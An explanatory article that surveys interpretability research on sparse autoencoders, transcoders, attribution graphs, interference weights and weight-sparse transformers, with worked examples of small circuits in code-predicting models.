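Many circuit diagrams connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, each of which does many unrelated jobs. To get finer parts, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features from a network's activations. People can describe many of these features in a few words. But the training does nothing to keep the connections between features few or meaningful, so people can understand many features without clearly understanding how one leads to another.

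### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder reads the activations a at one point in a network, computes a much longer list of feature activations f, and rebuilds a from f. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give the standard version:

- encoder: f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)
- decoder: â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_d
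- loss: ‖a − â‖² + φ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each dᵢ is a dictionary entry, a vector of length one in activation space. The last term of the loss is the L1 penalty, and φ sets its strength. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers per token, and Braun and colleagues used an autoencoder with 46,080 entries to describe them. In one run, an average of about 69 entries were active per token.

A sparse autoencoder's entries come out of training as lists of 768 numbers, without labels, unlike the functions on a SINDy user's list. Someone has to name each entry, usually by looking at the passages where it is most active. For large dictionaries, researchers use language models for this. A model describes what the passages have in common, then uses the description to predict whether highlighted words in other text activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability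 score.

A high score helps with the first of the three checks, describing each part, but not with tracing how the parts connect. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares this to reading code. People can reason about a function with five arguments, but hardly about one with 32,000, even if every argument has a clear name. Suppose we train one autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and each has 32 active features on a given token. The active features alone then have 1,024 possible connections between them, and the usual loss does not reduce these.

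### Do the features belong to the network or to its data?

The usual loss rewards an autoencoder for reproducing activations, whether or not later layers use what it reproduces. Braun and colleagues therefore tried training it end to end. They put the autoencoder's output back into GPT-2, ran the remaining layers, and penalised changes in the predicted probabilities of the next token. These are three of their autoencoders, chosen because they damaged GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts:

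| What the autoencoder has to match | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Rise in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Final predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Final predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard autoencoder in the first row needed at least roughly twice as many active features as the others. Many of its features must therefore describe details of the activations that hardly affect GPT-2's predictions.

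With end-to-end training, the altered network might reach the same prediction through different computations. When an autoencoder had to match only the final predictions, the activations in later layers moved much further from their original values. Braun and colleagues therefore added the version in the third row, which kept the later activations about as close to the originals as the standard autoencoder did, while still using far fewer features.

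In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features depend on the network having learned anything. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on both versions and scored the interpretability of 100 features from each. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits an earlier study where the scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

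A random network can give readable features because its input already has a sparse structure. Any particular word is rare, so we can write the activations as x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where most of the z's are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …, which has new directions but the same sparse coefficients. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that a random network with ReLUs can make its input look sparser than it was.

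Heap and colleagues' result rules out using a high average score as evidence that the features come from something the network learned. As they acknowledge, it doesn't mean that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In the trained ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. Other researchers, working on chess, found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts may not be rare in the way that words are, so the input alone explains less.

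### Circuits made of features

A better test of a feature is to change it and see what the network does. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such changes to build circuits from the features of Pythia-70M, a small language model. For example, to study how it chooses between "is" and "are", they compared sentences beginning "The teacher" and "The teachers". The effect of a feature is the change in the model's preference for "are" when we give the feature the value it has in the other sentence. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated most effects from slopes:

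effect ≈ (slope of the preference with respect to the feature) × (change in the feature)

They kept the features and connections with the largest estimated effects. To test a circuit, they set each node outside it to that node's average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance on average, while circuits of ordinary neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half.

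These numbers somewhat overstate how much the features explain. Autoencoders don't rebuild activations perfectly, and Marks and colleagues included the leftover errors, which nobody can interpret, as nodes in their circuits. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The test also left the first two layers intact, because parts there often handle specific words. The 86-node circuit that the researchers labelled by hand explained only 21% of the performance on its task.

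Marks and colleagues also showed that people can use the labels. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. On a balanced set, it got the profession right only 62% of the time. They then examined the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. Accuracy rose to 88.5% without any new labelled examples. This is stronger evidence than a description score, because wrong labels would have led them to remove the wrong features.

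Each of these circuits covers one behaviour, on examples that someone has chosen. Marks and colleagues automated this choice by grouping similar predictions and produced thousands of circuits, though they call evaluating such a collection an open problem. Even a collection this large doesn't describe what the network does on all inputs.

### From features to weights

To get a description that holds on every input, we would need to read the connections from the weights. This is difficult with ordinary autoencoders because an MLP layer lies between the earlier features and the later ones. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that each feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. How much one feature affects another can therefore change from one input to the next.

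A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP layer. It is a much wider MLP, with few units active at once, that learns to produce the same output from the same input. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of biological cells, gives the loss as

‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where ŷ is the transcoder's output and the z's are the activations of its units, which serve as features. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and readable as sparse autoencoders.

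Each transcoder feature has a read direction and a write direction. Feature i computes zᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ · x + bᵢ), where rᵢ is its read direction, then adds zᵢwᵢ to the residual stream, where wᵢ is its write direction. A feature j in a later layer takes the product of the stream with its own read direction rⱼ. Feature i therefore contributes

rⱼ · (zᵢwᵢ) = zᵢ × (wᵢ · rⱼ)

to the input of feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The other factor, wᵢ · rⱼ, is the virtual weight from i to j, and it is the same for every input. (Attention layers add further paths between features, which this formula leaves out.) If most virtual weights were zero, we could read the network much as we read a sparse one.

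### Connections that serve no purpose

Virtual weights are mostly not zero, partly because features share the residual stream. Suppose feature A writes in the direction (1, 0) and feature B in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A later feature A′ has to respond to A, so it reads in the direction (1, 0). Another, B′, has to respond to B, so it reads in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The virtual weights from A to A′ and from B to B′ are both 1, as they should be. But the virtual weight from A to B′ is

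1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

Nothing in the task calls for this connection. It exists only because the two directions aren't at right angles.

The network can make the extra connection from A to B′ harmless. If B′ subtracts 0.6 before its ReLU, its activation is 0 when A occurs alone and 0.4 when B occurs alone. As long as A and B never occur together, the connection has no effect. Someone reading the weights would still see a strong link from A to B′ and might invent a reason for it.

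A network in superposition has more features than dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. For 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, the typical (root mean square) overlap between two of them is at least 0.06. Each overlap may be small, but every feature has 4,095 of them and perhaps only a handful of connections that it needs.

Researchers at Anthropic call these connections interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) produced them in small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained two such networks from different random starting points, the useful connections were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy network, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so ignoring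 small weights would not separate them.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

Olah and colleagues say they developed attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph explains a network's output on a single prompt. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, and a virtual weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the stream at one layer and help to imitate the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. To make a graph, they:

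1. run the prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns and the transcoder's errors
2. replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, hold the attention patterns and the scaling steps between layers fixed, and add the errors back in, so that the output matches the original exactly
3. draw an edge from each active feature to each later one, equal to its activation times the weight between them
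4. remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output

With everything else fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the nonlinear step. In one example, the model completed the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right position. Those features then feed a feature for "DAG".

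Before pruning, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces by 20% the share of behaviour the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain. The diagrams people read are simplified further by hand.

A graph can match the output exactly and still show the wrong mechanism, because the errors and fixed attention patterns guarantee the match. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features and compared the effects in the substitute and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They also describe a case where the substitute may leave out a step. For a prompt about capitals, transcoders trained on each layer separately showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over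 several layers. The cross-layer version moved all the Copenhagen features to layer 1, so the graph no longer showed this interaction.

The original graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to trace attention patterns back to features, but each graph still covers only one prompt. We learn little about the next acronym from a graph for "DAG" and would need to make another, so the graph doesn't pass the third check.

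Virtual weights can be readable on a narrow set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku 10,000 additions of numbers below 100 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 directly promoted answers ending in 5. Limiting the features to those used in one kind of task removes many meaningless connections, but it requires choosing the task first.

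### Measuring interference in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference directly in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave 331 million weights, more than 100 times as many as in the original model.

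They gave the weights two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that directly affects the score of one possible next token, it is

½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives that token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if p is always close to zero when the source is active. Helpfulness measures how much the model's loss rises when we remove the weight. It is negative if the model does better without it.

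For example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the last token, "E", follows "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model counteract it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second.

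Large weights also mislead in other ways. One feature responds to line breaks in code, yet its largest positive weights come from a token's position in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, so these large weights don't show that the feature tracks position. The effective weights include strong negative ones from spaces, which keep the feature from responding to spaces, while attention to other code tokens determines when it becomes active.

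Turner and colleagues found no sharp boundary between useful weights and interference, so they don't give a single percentage for each. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped the model's predictions on average and 12.7% had no effect. The other 40% or so hurt predictions on average, though some of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Interference therefore makes the model much harder to interpret without making it much worse at predicting text.

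Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01, which corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number in the original model. When the researchers removed 99%, leaving about as many as the original has, the model performed badly.

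A more selective method might do better. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but this estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. They suspect the main problem is the choice of features rather than the choice of score, since the same network can have dense connections between one set of features and sparse connections between another.

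### Training features to interact sparsely

We can look for features that are sparsely connected as well as sparsely active. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) does this by changing the coordinates used to describe each layer's activations. The method removes directions that don't affect the output and aligns the rest with those that most strongly affect the next layer. In a network that does modular addition and another that classifies small images, it isolated the features that mattered for the output, and the researchers could interpret those features from their connections.

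The method did not work well on two language models, GPT-2 small and one with a million parameters trained on children's stories. The connections were sometimes sparser than with a standard choice of coordinates but remained fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. One possible reason is that a set of coordinates can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition.

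Farnik and colleagues kept the large dictionaries and added a penalty on connections. They train one autoencoder on an MLP layer's input x and another on its output y, keeping the k largest feature activations in each. Between them is the Jacobian J, a table of slopes in which Jᵢⱼ is how fast output feature i changes as we change input feature j. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

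apart from constant factors. With 32,000 features on each side, the full table would have about a billion entries per token. But only slopes between active features count, so with k = 32 there are at most 1,024 to calculate. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one standard autoencoder.

In language models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. At moderate strength, it made the reconstructions only slightly worse and left the features' interpretability scores about the same. A slope describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a larger one by lowering input features by 1, compared with a typical activation of 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs of input and output features, the slope predicted the resulting change almost exactly.

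Farnik and colleagues also repeated the comparison with random networks. Slopes were much sparser in trained networks than in random ones, and the penalty made a larger difference in the trained ones. So the sparsity of connections reflects something the network learned, which the description scores often failed to show. They call this finding preliminary.

The method makes slopes small but not exactly zero, and it covers one MLP layer at a time. It also measures connections separately on each token. An output feature might depend on five input features in one sentence and on five others in the next, so sparse slopes don't guarantee a short list of connections that holds for all inputs. Farnik and colleagues could generally interpret the most strongly connected pairs of features, but they call doing this properly a subtle problem and leave it to future work.

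Turner and colleagues describe a newer kind of cross-layer transcoder that switches off most virtual weights during training, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This targets interference directly, and the connections it removes are absent from the transcoder on every input. But the original network may still compute its answer in another way.

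## How are language models with mostly zero weights trained, and what can be read in them?

A sparse substitute for a network can only suggest how the original works. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided this problem by training the language model itself with almost all its weights at zero, so a reader can see every connection. Their models predict Python code. For a few simple behaviours, the researchers could trace the calculation from the opening token to the answer.

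### Training with a limit on nonzero weights

The models are transformers, usually with eight layers and a residual stream that holds 2,048 numbers, called channels, for each token. They were trained on about 35 billion tokens of Python code written by versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion of those tokens came from deliberately simple, repetitive code, in the hope that clear circuits would form even in small models.

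Training uses AdamW, a standard method that adjusts every weight a little at each step. After each adjustment, the procedure keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those largest in absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. This controls L0 directly, without an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to L0, but the resulting models predicted slightly worse.

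A weight at zero can become nonzero again, because AdamW still calculates an adjustment for it. Suppose a matrix may keep only its two largest weights and holds 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. If the next step adds 0.12 to the third weight, that weight is kept and the second is set to zero. If the step adds only 0.08, the third weight is set back to zero, and the following step starts from there.

The model starts dense, and the limit on nonzero weights tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. By the end, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The limit also covers the constants and the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, has to be higher when fewer nonzero weights are left. The procedure is meant to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights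 so that the neuron doesn't stop working.

Activations have a milder limit than weights. Wherever a layer reads from the stream, computes something or writes its result, the model keeps only the quarter of the values that are largest in absolute value. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between prediction and readability.

### Keeping the zeros meaningful

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. The common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean, which can turn zeros into other numbers. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3, −1, −1, −1) before rescaling. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square of the entries, so zeros stay zero and the same example becomes (2, 0, 0, 0). RMSNorm's own weights can also be merged into the next matrix without adding nonzero entries.

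They also gave the model a bigram table, which adds a fixed score to each possible next token based only on the current one. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so this dense table has about 4.2 million entries. The table doesn't make the model much harder to understand, because every entry has the same simple meaning. Without it, the model would have to use some of its few connections to store which tokens often follow each other.

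An attention layer contains many heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. In most of these models, each head has only 16 channels for each of its queries, keys and values. Gao and colleagues had the impression that small heads were more likely to do a single job. Small heads also make the model slower to run.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For example, it must close a string with a single or double quotation mark, or put `in` or a colon after part of a loop. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it.

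The nodes include single neurons, attention channels, and residual stream channels at the points where a layer reads or writes them. Each nonzero weight counts as an edge, so a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, they attach an adjustable number, or mask, to each node. If the mask is positive, the node works normally. If it is negative, the node is fixed at its average value over the training text, for every token and every prompt. Training then adjusts the masks, but not the model's weights, to minimise

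task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much each extra node costs. A mask that switches abruptly has the same problem as L0, since a small change usually has no effect. The procedure therefore calculates slopes as if the switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. Afterwards it adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. It also rescales and shifts the final scores, a step that Gao and colleagues say may not be justified in general.

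The results depend on several settings, so the researchers repeated the search 256 times for each combination of model and task. Learning the masks produced much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effects.

Replacing activations with their averages can also reveal what activation patching, another common test, misses. Activation patching swaps activations between two prompts that need different answers. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations doesn't show how the model copies the name. Replacing the activations with their averages removes the name and shows that the model needs it.

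### Smaller circuits, weaker models

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python equally well. When Gao and colleagues switched off a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as one of sufficiency.

The main measure of readability was the number of edges in each task's circuit, averaged across tasks with a geometric mean, so doubling the edges in one circuit and halving them in another cancel out. In models of a fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Training on more text generally improved predictions but made the circuits larger.

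Gao and colleagues varied the limit from 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights. When they kept the limit fixed and made the models wider by adding channels and neurons, predictions improved and circuits shrank. A wider model can spread the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron needs fewer of them. It can give two concepts separate neurons where a narrow model might have to combine them.

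Edge counts don't measure whether people understand the circuits, so the researchers studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple and removed some unnecessary nodes that pruning had missed. The average circuits in the scaling comparison had hundreds or thousands of edges, so these three are not typical.

### Closing a string

The simplest circuit decides whether to end a string with `')` or `")`. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works in two steps:

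1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects the token `("` and another detects `('`. Together they write to two channels. The quote detector is positive after either token, while the quote-type channel is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, the last token looks back for a position where the quote detector is positive, and copies the quote type from there.

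An attention head uses a query for the current token and a key and a value for each token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, each proportional to e raised to the power of its score, and averages the values, weighted by these shares.

We can follow this on the prompt `print("red fox`, assuming it splits into four tokens and using rounder numbers than the model's weights. The query is always 6, the key is the quote detector, and the value is the quote type.

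| | `print` | `("` | `red` | `fox` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-quote neuron, D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-quote neuron, S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quote detector, D + S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quote type, D − S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, 6 × detector | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 0.002 | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The head's output is 0.993 × 1, or about +0.99, which favours `")`. If the string had opened with a single quotation mark, S would be 1 and D would be 0. The detector would still be 1, so the head would attend to the same position, but the quote type would be −1 and the output about −0.99, which favours `')`. Even with 200 other tokens in the prompt, the opening quotation mark would get about two-thirds of the attention, and the output would keep the right sign.

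The nine edges are two into the neurons, four from the neurons to the two channels, one into the key, one into the value, and one from the value to the output channel. The query needs no edge because it is treated as a constant, which slightly simplifies the model. Fixing the query for all text raised the model's loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147.

Gao and colleagues also checked what the nodes do on ordinary Python, outside the task. Some nodes kept the same meaning, but others did not. The output channel was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings, though the researchers chose this node as an especially clear example. The circuit as drawn has no step that detects the end of a string, so other parts of the model probably help return the channel to zero. The nine edges explain the model's behavior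 on the task well, but they may not fully explain what the same nodes do elsewhere.

### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is inside another list. The circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested, in three steps:

1. The token `[` writes to three channels, which a value channel in an attention head adds up to form an open-bracket detector.
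2. The head's query is almost zero, so every token gets an equal share of attention. The head therefore takes a plain average of the detector over the whole text so far and writes it to another channel as the nesting depth.
3. A head in a later layer uses this depth as its query. It has an attention sink, a constant that competes with the tokens for attention. If the depth is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If the depth is high enough, the tokens win and the head promotes `]]`.

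The last step works as a cutoff because a token's share of attention changes quickly with its score. A token whose score is 3 below the sink's gets about 5% of the attention the two share, and one whose score is 3 above gets about 95%.

The averaging in the second step is a weakness because the average falls as the list gets longer. Suppose the detector is 1 for each open bracket and 0 otherwise, and the cutoff is 0.075. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one bracket averages 0.05 and a nested list with two averages 0.10, so the model gets both right. But after 30 tokens the nested list's average has fallen to 0.067, below the cutoff, so the model would close it with a single bracket.

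Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full, unpruned model. As they made nested lists longer, the depth channel weakened and the model began to close them with `]` instead of `]]`. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket earlier in the code would cause the opposite mistake, because the circuit treats two brackets in 20 tokens as nesting even if one is unrelated to the list. Putting a stray `[` in a comment did make the model close a flat list with `]]`.

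These predictions are the best evidence that people understood something about the model. The researchers predicted failures on inputs they had not used to find the circuit, and someone who knew only the circuit's purpose would have had little reason to expect those failures.

Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so the weakness isn't unique to sparse training. The dense models may also count brackets by averaging, but the shared error doesn't prove this, because other ways of tracking brackets could become unreliable on long lists too.

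The drawing of this circuit has seven nodes and four edges, but it took more manual work than the drawing of the string circuit. The next attention layer strengthens the depth signal, and a later MLP layer strengthens the final answer. Gao and colleagues removed both and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they tested whether the removed parts did anything else that mattered. Replacing each part's contribution with a simple multiple of the earlier signal recovered roughly four-fifths of the loss caused by removing it. This suggests that the parts are mostly, but perhaps not entirely, redundant.

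### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit has to continue code that uses a variable called `current`. If an earlier line was `current = set()`, the next token should be `.add`. If it was `current = ""`, the next token should be `+=`. When the variable appears again, the model knows its name but has to find its type. At the earlier `set()` token, it knows the type but has to record whose type it is. The circuit connects the two with two attention heads:

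1. A head in layer 4 looks at recent tokens and copies the name `current` to the position of `set()` or `""`.
2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 searches for a position that carries this name. It finds the earlier position and copies the type from there.

Gao and colleagues understand this circuit only partly. They can describe the route the information takes, but not every channel along it has a clear meaning of its own. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, says such partial explanations are still useful for predicting behaviour. The variable has the same name throughout this version of the task, so the circuit doesn't show whether the same channels would work for other names.

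### Reading a model without a task

All three circuits came from pruning, which needs examples of the behaviour to be explained, so it only works for behaviour that someone has thought to test. To find out what else a model does, we would have to start with one of its parts and follow all its connections, without knowing which ones matter.

For this reason, Gao and colleagues also counted every edge that touches the parts of each circuit:

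| Circuit | Main parts | Edges in the drawing | All edges touching the parts | Could someone trace it without a task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 9 | 41 | They are optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 4 | 283 | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a type | 7 attention channels | No count given | 100 | Perhaps difficult |

In the string circuit, a reader would have to look at 41 edges to find the nine that matter for closing strings, which seems manageable. The bracket circuit has 283 edges, plus another 1,217 that touch the parts left out of the drawing. Its six channels average 47 edges each. If other parts of the model are similar, following every connection for two steps would lead to more than 2,000 places, compared with about 100 for the string circuit.

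In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested a more direct way to read a model without choosing a task. They took single nonzero weights from the MLP layers, set each to zero, and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is a number from a certain list".

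To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. For a good rule, this undoes at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else undoes no more than 25%. The rule also may not apply to more than half of all positions, because otherwise a rule that always applies would get a perfect score.

In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 37% of the sampled weights passed on the text used to write the rules, compared with 12% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. When each rule also had to work reliably across ten new pieces of text, 15% passed in the sparse model and 0.4% in Pythia. These two models were trained on different kinds of text, so a fairer comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, for which the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%.

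Weight sparsity therefore helps people describe individual connections, but most of the nonzero weights still had no short description that passed. The pass rate was higher for the weights with the largest effects, at about a quarter in the sparse models. Even a description that passes covers only when a connection matters. We would still have to work out what the connection contributes and how it combines with others.

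### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models need too much compute to replace ordinary ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and linked the two with bridges before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

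Training the pair reduces several errors at once. The sparse model has to predict text, and each bridge has to translate accurately in both directions. Hybrids of the two models should also give the same predictions as the dense model. In some hybrids, the dense model runs the early layers, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. In others, the sparse model runs first.

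A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers. Each of the eight can come from either the sparse model or the dense one, which gives 256 combinations. Training uses only the combinations that switch from one model to the other once. If the training works, each sparse layer does roughly the same job as the corresponding dense layer.

To test this, the researchers changed one readable channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. They ran two tests on a four-layer dense model:

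- **Quotation marks:** The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single one. After translation, the same change greatly increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark.
- **Colons:** In Python, `while True` needs a colon after it, while `return True` is followed by a new line. One sparse channel was strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. They gave the dense model a line ending in `return True` and changed this channel to its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

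The results suggest that the sparse channels can help locate information stored in the dense model. They don't establish that the dense model computes this information through the same connections as the sparse model. The bridges were trained to make the models correspond, and the researchers chose both channels by hand. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

They also found that the sparse and dense models did poorly on largely the same tokens, with about as much agreement as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is encouraging for learning about dense models from sparse ones, but it compares the models' performance, not how they work.

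### What remains hard to read

Even in sparse models, a concept can be spread over several nodes that also have other functions, especially in complicated tasks, though this happens much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful enough to persist despite the pressure towards sparsity. Alternatively, the models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

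A node's meaning can also depend on how strongly it is active, in which case we have to explain its size and not just when it is on. The nesting-depth channel has one level outside lists, another in a flat list and a third in a nested one. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, so later tokens get more attention.

Gao and colleagues tested how much these sizes matter by allowing each node in a circuit only two values. Many circuits still worked, though the results were noisy. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights generally did better. Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also helped, even though it makes circuits larger. The model with the fewest connections is therefore not always the one whose parts are easiest to describe.

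They also say that replacing nodes with their average values is an imperfect test of a circuit. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text and swaps the values of nodes that are supposed to mean the same thing.

### Why the zeros don't save any work

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, even when only one in 1,000 of their weights is nonzero.

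Multiplying by all the zeros is often faster than skipping them, mainly because the nonzero weights are scattered. Graphics processors multiply matrices quickly by moving large blocks of numbers into special circuits. An H100, a processor widely used for AI, can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its more flexible general-purpose circuits. Using the general-purpose circuits to skip the zeros became worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

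Some chips can skip zeros if every group of four weights contains at least two. This at most doubles the speed, and Gao and colleagues gained less than that. Chips designed for scattered nonzero weights would still need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, so the researchers think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

Training is also inefficient. The procedure calculates an adjustment for every possible connection to determine which zero weights should become nonzero again, and AdamW stores running averages for every connection. A network with a billion possible connections and a million nonzero weights therefore takes roughly as much compute and memory to train as a dense network with a billion weights. Many neurons also stop activating on any input during training, so part of the network's width goes unused.

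Some of this waste is avoidable. Gao and colleagues expect that training could update the choice of connections less often, or find promising ones without calculating every adjustment. In some experiments they tightened the limit within the first few steps and got similar final losses, so training may not need a long dense phase either.

### Attempts to make readable models cheaper

Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a survey a year later, Barez and colleagues still describe this as difficult and say it takes much more computation than ordinary training. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to produce a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion weights. They don't expect to train the most advanced models this way. An alternative that needs less computation is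 to build a bridged sparse model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and leave the rest of the dense model unexplained.

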